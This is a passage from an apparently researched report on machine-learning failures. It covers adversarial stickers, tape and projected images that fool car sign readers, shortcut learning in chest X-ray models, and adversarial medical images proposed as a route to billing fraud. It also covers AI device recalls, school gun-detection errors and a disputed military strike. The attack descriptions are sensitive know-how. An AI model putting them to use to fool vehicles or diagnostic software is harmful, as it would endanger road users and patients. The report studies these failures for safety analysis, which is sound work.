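Designers also cannot tell a vehicle to ignore written instructions, because roadworkers hold up signs. One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 concerned cars that did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic. *CHAI* argues that a machine must decide whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and its task. This is harder than checking a PIN, because the car may need to obey a stranger. A planner can still refuse any instruction that would take a car into a closed road or a drone down onto a crowd, no matter who gave it.

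### Has anyone been harmed?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as tests, showing that they are possible but not that anyone has been hurt. Nassi and colleagues cite "minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" as one reason companies underestimate the danger. They are referring to attacks on machine learning systems in general, and their wording allows that some have occurred.

Few known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a burglar who got in through a voice-controlled door would leave no broken lock. The assistant's account may keep a record of the command, and Sugawara and colleagues used such logs to confirm that their laser had worked. But those logs showed the words the device had recognised, which the owner could also have spoken.

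## Can altered signs and road markings fool real cars, and has anyone been harmed?

Anyone can get to a road sign, whereas a one-pixel attack requires access to the image file. A change to the sign has to keep working as the distance, viewing angle and light change. Researchers have fooled production cars this way in tests, but their methods often fail on other cars. None of the crash investigations described so far found that someone had deliberately fooled a car.

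### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers designed to pass for graffiti on a real stop sign. Their network then labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The network misread the sign in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, although it read an unaltered sign correctly every time.

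The team tested the stickers on a network they had trained themselves, not on a car. They knew all the network's weights when they designed the stickers, and they cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. With rougher cropping, the network gave the intended wrong label about 70% of the time.

Before reading a sign, a car also has to find it in the scene, using a detector. Other researchers soon reported that these stickers did not fool the best detectors, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Eykholt's team replied that an improved version also fooled a detector.

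### A production car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman printed speed limit signs with grey blemishes that could pass for wear or sun damage. They set up the signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h (19 to 43 mph). Around 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

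The researchers had picked these signs from about 1,500 candidates after screening them on a different network, so 40% is the success rate of their best designs. They counted a sign as successful if the car's sign reader showed the wrong limit they had chosen or froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected. They recorded only the sign reader's output, so the test doesn't show that the car would have changed speed. They did not name the car or report any reply from its maker.

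### Tape and stickers in front of a Tesla

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. The lab did not give the car's speed in its announcement, and Morgulis and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown the effect in real driving conditions.

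The South China Morning Post reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "solid work". Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. The driver who died at Mountain View a year earlier had not overridden Autopilot. The lane line there was worn, but nobody had tampered with it.

The security company McAfee tested two 2016 Teslas with cameras made by Mobileye, whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles. Its researchers began with a set of stickers that had fooled their own network, then removed them one by one. With only a small piece of black tape left on the sign, the car still read a 35 mph limit as 85. McAfee's own network had handled randomly placed stickers and partly covered signs, so the commercial camera may have been easier to fool than that network.

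The tape also made the cruise control start accelerating the car towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This happened only if the driver switched on the cruise control in one particular way, which set the target speed to the limit the car had read.

Mobileye replied that the same change could fool a human driver and that it had designed the system to assist drivers (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). It added that autonomous cars would check camera readings against maps and other data. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla told McAfee of any plan to fix the cars already on the road. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera resisted the tape, though McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited.

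### Signs and people made of light

Ben Nassi and others at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used projected images instead of stickers. In *MobilBye* (2019), they projected a speed limit sign from a drone while driving a Renault Captur through a town. The car carried a Mobileye 630 PRO, which warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake. The device displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30.

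The device ignored most of the absurd speed limits that the group projected, such as 3 or 43, but it displayed a projected 69 as 60 and a projected 180 as 110. It rejected signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour and size, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. It could register an image that lasted a tenth of a second. Mobileye's executives insisted that this was not a flaw, because the system had seen an image of a road sign and accepted it.

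Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested Tesla's Model X in *Phantom of the ADAS*. Autopilot braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, slowing from 18 to 14 mph in a test described in Security Affairs' article of the same name. It also stopped the car in the road for a stop sign that appeared briefly in a video advertisement.

Accounts differ on how briefly the image appeared. The group's website gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, but a Wired article, reprinted as Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye. Wired's figures are probably safer to use because they separate the two devices. The test used a television-sized screen beside a small road, so it is only indirect evidence about motorway billboards.

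Tesla repeated that Autopilot is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. It declined to comment on the findings because some tests had used an experimental stop-sign feature, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*.

Charlie Miller, who led autonomous-vehicle security at Cruise, told Wired that lidar would defeat projected images, since it measures distance and a picture of a pedestrian has no depth. Lidar is a good defense against projected people and cars, but it helps less with an altered speed limit sign, because the sign is there and only its number is wrong.

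Nassi warned that a car "will probably have some accidents" if it ignores anything a second sensor doesn't confirm. Uber faced a similar choice when it held back braking to avoid false alarms. The Ben-Gurion group proposed a program that uses only the camera image to judge whether an object is real, based on the object's depth, surface, lighting and surroundings. In the group's own tests, the program had a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives.

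### Three published attacks and four recent cars

Each of these demonstrations tested one or two products, and was usually run by the researchers who had devised the attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried other teams' attacks on a wider range of cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tested four popular models from 2023 and 2024, which they identified only as being among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

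The researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera, including the one behind the 2017 stickers, and designed each attack on two publicly available networks. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs; one car could recognise both. That made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, and the team ran each one three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

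In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks. One of those papers had also reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but its method failed on all four cars in this test.

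An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. The overall pattern is much more certain than the result for any one car, though nobody knows how it would change at 30 mph or in poor light.

### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested kept the sign in memory until they passed it. An attack that makes such a car see a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed every time the car could detect it.

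Suppose an attack has a chance *x* of success at each look, the car gets *m* looks, and the looks are independent. Then

*chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ*

*chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ*

If the attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five looks, it hides a real sign about 3% of the time and creates a false one about 97% of the time.

The same reasoning changes how to interpret the 2017 result. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote among its frames. If frames were independent, stickers that fool 84.8% of them would fool a majority of ten frames about 99% of the time, but all ten only about 19% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, since a sticker that works at 20 metres probably still works at 19, but fooling a majority would still be easier than fooling all ten.

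Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks with a more detailed version of this model, using printed stop signs and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The table shows how much memory affects their results.

| Hiding attack, by year of publication | Known network, average per frame | Known network, with memory | Unfamiliar networks, average per frame | Unfamiliar networks, with memory |
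|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (the sticker method) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the car park roof, because the one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably explain much of the rest.

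Memory also has a drawback, because a car retains false signs just as well as correct ones. In the model, the 2019 team's methods, when used on unfamiliar networks, succeed 12.4% of the time at hiding a stop sign but 64.2% of the time at making one appear.

### Newer tests

In the most recent test on production cars, Ma, Wang and colleagues (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign-recognition systems classify as a particular road sign. The pictures fooled the systems in cars from two leading, unnamed brands 97% of the time, across two types of sign and several positions.

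This is compatible with the low success rate on the car park roof, because creating a false sign is the easier task for an attacker. The two studies also share authors, who knew about the memory effect. But two cars are a small sample, and the team measured what the sign readers reported. The team's finding that the pictures always triggered an unnecessary emergency stop comes from a simulation.

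Other recent tests were further removed from cars on sale. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used a display of infrared light, which many cameras detect and people can't see, to make sign-reading networks misclassify signs. It reports high success rates in outdoor tests of 12 networks. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives in front of another and displays images that steer the one behind to a destination the attacker chooses. The researchers tested this attack in a simulator and on a small model car. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses pictures that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. In simulated sunny or cloudy weather, they worked every time at 7 to 8 metres, which a car at 50 mph covers in about a third of a second.

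### Is it a practical danger?

Sceptics argue that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take it down, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and works on human drivers too. A moving car's camera also captures the sign in many frames, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this protects some cars against alterations meant to hide signs from their software.

A misread sign also has to affect the driving before it can hurt anyone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, links a missed sign to a broken traffic rule only in certain scenarios and when the car has no map data. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some adversarial patches cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving. McAfee's head of threat research, Steve Povolny, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone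 would use such an attack before truly autonomous cars arrived. Robotaxis have since arrived, and Waymo's combine cameras with lidar and detailed maps, while Tesla's have no lidar.

The argument about taking down a sign applies less well to false signs. When a car reads an advertisement as a stop sign, the driver sees an ordinary advertisement and has no reason to expect the car to brake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, stressed how little access an attacker needs: "you just have to access the world that we're in".

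Cars make such mistakes even with no attacker present, which is the better reply to the sceptics. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows one Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. The researchers reproduced the sign error on a Mobileye 630 PRO and found that its detector did not use a sign's colour or context. *PaniCar* (2025) treats the flashing lights of ordinary emergency vehicles as a threat to driver-assistance cameras. If Tesla's engineers were right about why the car turned at Mountain View, the worn line there contributed to a death.

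These cases show that natural misreadings happen, but not how often. They also don't prove that ordinary dirt or graffiti will have the same effect as a carefully designed sticker, since researchers usually have to search for designs that work. In both the natural and deliberate cases, the car acted on one camera's reading without checking whether it made sense. A burger restaurant's sign is in the wrong place for a stop sign, and an 85 mph limit is implausible on a road where the previous limit was 35.

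The sceptics are therefore probably right about attackers, at least for hidden signs, but that isn't a good reason for carmakers to ignore the tests. Although engineers don't know how to make a network immune to adversarial examples, they can program a car to compare a speed limit with a map, check a sign's colour or reject a sudden 50 mph jump in the limit. Leaving out such checks is a failure of quality assurance, whether the error results from vandalism or from an ordinary sight such as the moon. Map checks can be wrong, because maps go out of date and temporary signs at roadworks are meant to contradict them.

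### Injuries, and whether anyone would know

None of the tests or crash investigations described here includes a confirmed injury from an adversarial attack on a car's vision. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". Tesla told Tencent in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent's report. Both statements are old, and Tesla had an interest in saying that its customers were unaffected.

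Official crash data could not show whether such attacks have harmed anyone. Tesla blacks out the narrative in nearly all of its crash reports, and a company can describe only what it has noticed. A car braking for a projected pedestrian would also seem to its driver much like the Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing in front of them, which NHTSA investigated for four years. Nothing suggests that any of those cases was an attack, and a software error is far more likely, but a complaint from a driver who saw an empty road wouldn't distinguish the two.

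Investigators' ability to detect an attack depends mainly on the evidence it leaves. A sticker stays on the sign, so investigators could photograph it and test it on the same software, but they would first have to suspect it. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti, and many people who saw McAfee's tape didn't realise anyone had altered the sign.

The Ben-Gurion group pointed out that projected images and hacked billboards leave no physical trace at the scene. The best evidence would then be the car's recording. At 20 frames a second, a common rate for car cameras, an image lasting 0.42 seconds appears in about eight frames. The recording could also show an infrared display that witnesses couldn't see.

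Investigators would need the video, because a log of the software's decisions doesn't show what the camera saw. The Uber car's log recorded a label for Herzberg at each moment, and the NTSB could tell the labels were wrong because it knew she was there. But if a car's log recorded a stop sign where there was none, the entry would be the same whether the camera had seen a hacked billboard or a Burger King sign.

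## What has gone wrong in medicine, weapon detection and military targeting?

Unlike a driverless car, which acts by itself, software that reads medical scans, looks for guns or suggests military targets usually advises a person. Its errors do harm only if someone acts on them or takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

### X-rays that give away the hospital

A neural network can score well on medical images by recognising something that tends to accompany a disease instead of the disease itself, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

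Researchers scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The network got much of its 0.931 score by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, because most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, would score 0.861. This doesn't help when all the X-rays come from one hospital, and the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It was therefore about as good in Indiana as at Mount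 Sinai, and the 0.931 had overstated its ability.

A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left or right, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

To check that networks use such clues, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

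| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Score, same two hospitals | Score, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Its Indiana scores were lower for every uneven split, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each of those scores could be off by about 0.09 either way.

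Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency-department ones every time, partly because the departments used different scanners. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards. Other shortcuts may work in every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube instead of the collapse. It would then do well in tests but miss patients who don't have a tube yet.

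Developers of several early COVID-19 models took all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all their X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a model the same way, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific papers and websites and more than 100,000 X-rays of uninfected patients from NIH. The model lost half its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

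They then edited X-rays to find out what the model was using. When they swapped the left-right markers between one infected and one uninfected patient, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the infected set tended to be positioned that way.

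Testing a model on data from a second hospital reveals many shortcuts, but not those present in both hospitals' data. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning appeared in both of their collections, so even some of the remaining performance may have been spurious. More data from the same sources wouldn't fix this, but better data collection might. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that COVID-19 status could be inferred from sharpness and contrast in one popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Even a collection that passes this test can contain other shortcuts.

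A model's performance can also fall within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model scored 0.76 on its original test patients and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, whose X-ray collection ended almost a year later. The drop alone doesn't show that the model relied on a shortcut, since the disease and the patients may also have changed.

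Shortcut learning fits the quality assurance explanation well. The defect is in the data, and the usual test set has the same defect, just as the fruit scale's test pictures contained no green bananas. Zech's team published its warning more than a year before the pandemic, and the developers who mixed data sources in 2020 could have checked for the problem with methods that already existed.

### Altered scans and billing fraud

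Medical classifiers are also open to deliberate attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) trained three networks, modelled on well-known published ones, to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked the networks by altering images, either with changes too faint for a person to see or with visible patches. They created some attacks using the target network itself and others using a separately trained network of the same design.

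| Image | Eye disease, accuracy | Collapsed lung, accuracy | Melanoma, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, made on the target network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, made on a separate network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, made on the target network | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, made on a separate network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

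In the control, shown in the last row, covering part of the picture with a piece of a real scan did far less damage, so the designed pattern caused most of the failures. But the separate network had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might not know. The team also tested its own networks, not products used in a hospital.

Finlayson and colleagues propose billing fraud as the motive. American doctors often earn more for doing more procedures, and some already cheat. A Florida dermatologist, for example, received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer responded by paying for surgery only when a network confirmed the diagnosis, a dishonest doctor could alter the images so that the network always agreed. Submitting another patient's scan would be simpler, but scans are nearly as individual as fingerprints, and an insurer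 could check for copies. A faintly altered scan would still match the patient. If the doctor chose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, a human reviewer would have trouble proving fraud.

Attackers can also have the opposite incentive. An insurer could make a system miss mild disease to avoid paying for treatment, and a drug company could make a trial's results look better.

These scenarios are hypothetical and depend on insurers or regulators letting an algorithm make the decision. Fraudsters can also still exaggerate billing codes without machine learning. The faint changes require access to the image file, as do the one-pixel tests on pathology images. The team's most practical suggestion is for the scanner to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it takes it, so that an auditor can detect later tampering, though this wouldn't catch a patch placed in front of the lens.

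### Recalls and injury reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,600 medical devices that use AI (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

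*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. The study counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a single problem could add several recalls to the total. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. The difference between 60 and 43 probably comes from how each team matched devices to recall notices.

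Recalls tend to come early. The median time from authorisation to recall in Ren's study was 458 days, and 43% of the recalls in Lee's study came within a year. These figures overstate the pattern somewhat, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, but the early peak remains after allowing for this. Lee's team calculated that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year in the next two.

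It is harder to tell whether clinical testing prevents recalls. The table uses Ren's figures.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a study were recalled three times as often as devices with one. But hardware made an even bigger difference, and a scanner with a faulty part can be recalled even if its neural network works correctly. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics, devices with no information about a study had a 39% higher recall rate than those with a study. The 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, which is compatible with no effect.

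Lee and colleagues found a clearer link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without validation. They adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. Missing clinical evidence may well lead to recalls, but these studies don't prove that it does, or establish how many recalls came from a trained model. Lee's team classified 109 of the 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to a model error, though a bad sensor could cause those too.

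Reports of injuries are even weaker evidence. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, counts at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list, but only 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious reports involve TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the four years after, it received at least 100 reports, describing injuries to at least ten people. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, said there is no credible evidence that the system caused any injury, and that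 the reports show only that it was in use when something went wrong.

The same distinction applies to Tesla's crash reports, where a system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. Reports about TruDi came in roughly nine times as fast after the change, which deserves an investigation, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in either period. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a set of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm.

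### A trial in which AI found more cancers

Recall counts leave out the patients helped by the same kind of software. The best evidence of benefit is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published it in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

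Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the screening had missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, according to ecancer's report of January 2026.

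This is stronger evidence than a high score on stored images, because the trial compared radiologists using the software with ordinary practice on women being screened. But it covers only one system in one country's screening programme, so a hospital with different scanners or patients would still need to check for the kind of drop in performance that Zech's team found.

The result also depends on how doctors respond when the software is wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment with 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which part of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

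Sixteen clinics in Kenya used a language model for advice. Reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. However, a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious harm was attributed to the model.

### A missed gun and a crisp packet

Schools have bought similar image-recognition software to spot guns on their security cameras. In 2025, Omnilert's software missed a gun in one American school district and raised a false alarm in another.

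On 22 January, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, then killed himself. The software raised no alarm beforehand. The school district said that the gunman's position relative to the cameras had kept the system from recognising the weapon, and that the system did react later to guns carried by the police. Omnilert also said its cameras had no view of the gun. Both had reasons to prefer that explanation to a faulty classifier. If they are right, a better network would not have helped, and the failure was relying on a system that can't detect a gun in a bag, under a coat or too far from a camera.

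On 20 October, the software flagged a 16-year-old who was holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

People had reviewed the alert twice before that. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team had looked at the image and passed it on to the district's safety staff. The safety staff decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who did not know it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert said its process had "functioned as intended".

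The first reviewers endorsed the software's mistake. A second group corrected it, but the correction didn't stop the response. The classifier's error was understandable, since the student was holding the packet in both hands with a finger out. Ordinary engineering, however, could have handled the cancellation. A system can send it to everyone who received the alert, and a school can require a confirmed alert before anyone calls the police.

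### Why most alarms are false

Making the software more sensitive would help with guns that are hard to see, but it would also flag more crisp packets. Guns in schools are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If *p* is the share of cases with a real gun, *s* the chance that the detector catches one and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless object, then

*share of alerts that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)*

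Suppose the cameras observe a million people, each holding one object, and one of the objects is a gun. The detector catches 90% of guns and wrongly flags one harmless object in 10,000. On average, it will raise 0.9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real. Even if the detector raised a hundred times fewer false alarms, about half of its alerts would still be false.

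These numbers are invented, but the chest X-ray network had the same problem with real patients. Only 1% of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. When set to miss very few cases, the network caught 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases but also flagged about 2,900 X-rays without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of its warnings were correct.

Human review can greatly reduce false alarms. In the gun example, if reviewers dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms and forwarded every real one, about one false alert would remain for each real one. But reviewers would have to stay alert through about a hundred false alarms for every gun, and this kind of work produces automation complacency. They may also forward doubtful images because missing a gun seems much worse than raising a false alarm. The false alarm in Baltimore County also carried a risk of death, because it put a teenager in front of armed police.

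### The disputed strike on Minab

The cause of the deadliest case is disputed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude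 had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have processed it correctly and still proposed a school as a target. Officers approving targets at that pace may have had little time to check. The Pentagon, which has the records that could settle the question, had not released its findings by 26 November.

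## Which faults lie in ordinary code and which in the trained model?

After many of the failures described so far, outsiders could not tell whether the fault was in the trained model or in the ordinary code around it. The repair depends on which it was. A programmer can find a faulty line of code, change it and check that the program now behaves correctly. Because a trained model has no such line, its makers have to change the data or the training and then test the result.

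### Five places for a fault

The training data can be wrong before anyone builds a network. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 developers and researchers, and wrong labels were among the most common problems the interviewees had met. If some cyclists in street pictures are labeled as pedestrians, the network learns the error even though all the code is correct.

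Developers can also design or train the network badly. One interviewee's team assumed it needed at least four layers in each half of its network, then found that half as many worked better. Another interviewee changed the learning rate, the step size in the training formula, by a factor of 10 or 100 and saw accuracy shift by up to 15%.

The network runs on a framework, a shared library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch that does the arithmetic. Makers of driving software usually train a model in one framework on large computers, then convert it for another that runs fast on the car's hardware. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that in-vehicle frameworks crashed, in some cases because they ran short of memory. It also found that some models gave different outputs in the car's framework than in the training framework, for instance because of errors in numerical precision.

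Finally, ordinary code connects the model to the sensors and controls. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that held two sets of signals, one from the car's own perception and one from an external source. When the perception data were too old, the program should have discarded them, but it cleared the external signals instead. Developers fixed this by correcting one variable name. Uber's rule of discarding an object's tracking history whenever its label changed was also part of this connecting code, although Uber's engineers had intended it.

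A fault's symptoms don't always show whether it lies in the code or in the trained model. One of Humbatova's interviewees had loaded data with the channels (in a picture, the colours) in the wrong position. The program still ran without an error message, and the interviewee never understood how. A coding error like this can look just like a badly trained model, so a team might waste months collecting more pictures.

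### What developers write down and what they remember

Humbatova's team also read 1,059 discussions and code changes from GitHub and Stack Overflow. Only 149 of these described a fault specific to deep learning. The interviews supplied another 226. The researchers sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings: the model, its inputs, its training, GPU use, and calls to the framework. They then showed 15 categories to 21 other developers, and at least half of the developers had encountered each of 13 categories.

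The two sources differ on which faults are common. Data in the wrong shape came up 21 times online and five times in interviews. This mistake often stops a program with an error message, so people ask about it. A shortage of training data came up in 14 interview passages and never online, and wrong labels came up 12 times in interviews and once online. Public code records therefore contain very little evidence of faults in data, even for projects that depend on data.

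In an early check of 100 randomly chosen GitHub items from deep learning projects, researchers found that 97 had nothing to do with how the project used its deep learning framework. Most of the 97 were generic programming bugs, and the researchers filtered such items out.

### Bugs in open-source driving software

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known count of faults in driving software. It covers Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two open-source systems that companies also use. The team searched 16,851 code changes up to July 2019 for accepted fixes, using words such as "bug" and "fault", and two researchers separately classified each fix. The table groups their smaller categories.

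| Cause | Apollo | Autoware | Share of all 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly implemented algorithm | 74 | 65 | 27.9% |
| Configuration, such as build settings | 34 | 102 | 27.3% |
| Wrong or missing condition | 33 | 17 | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 36 | 13 | 9.8% |
| Wrong value assigned to a variable | 25 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Numerical error | 14 | 15 | 5.8% |
| Memory or simultaneous processes | 8 | 13 | 4.2% |
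| Other | 19 | 9 | 5.6% |

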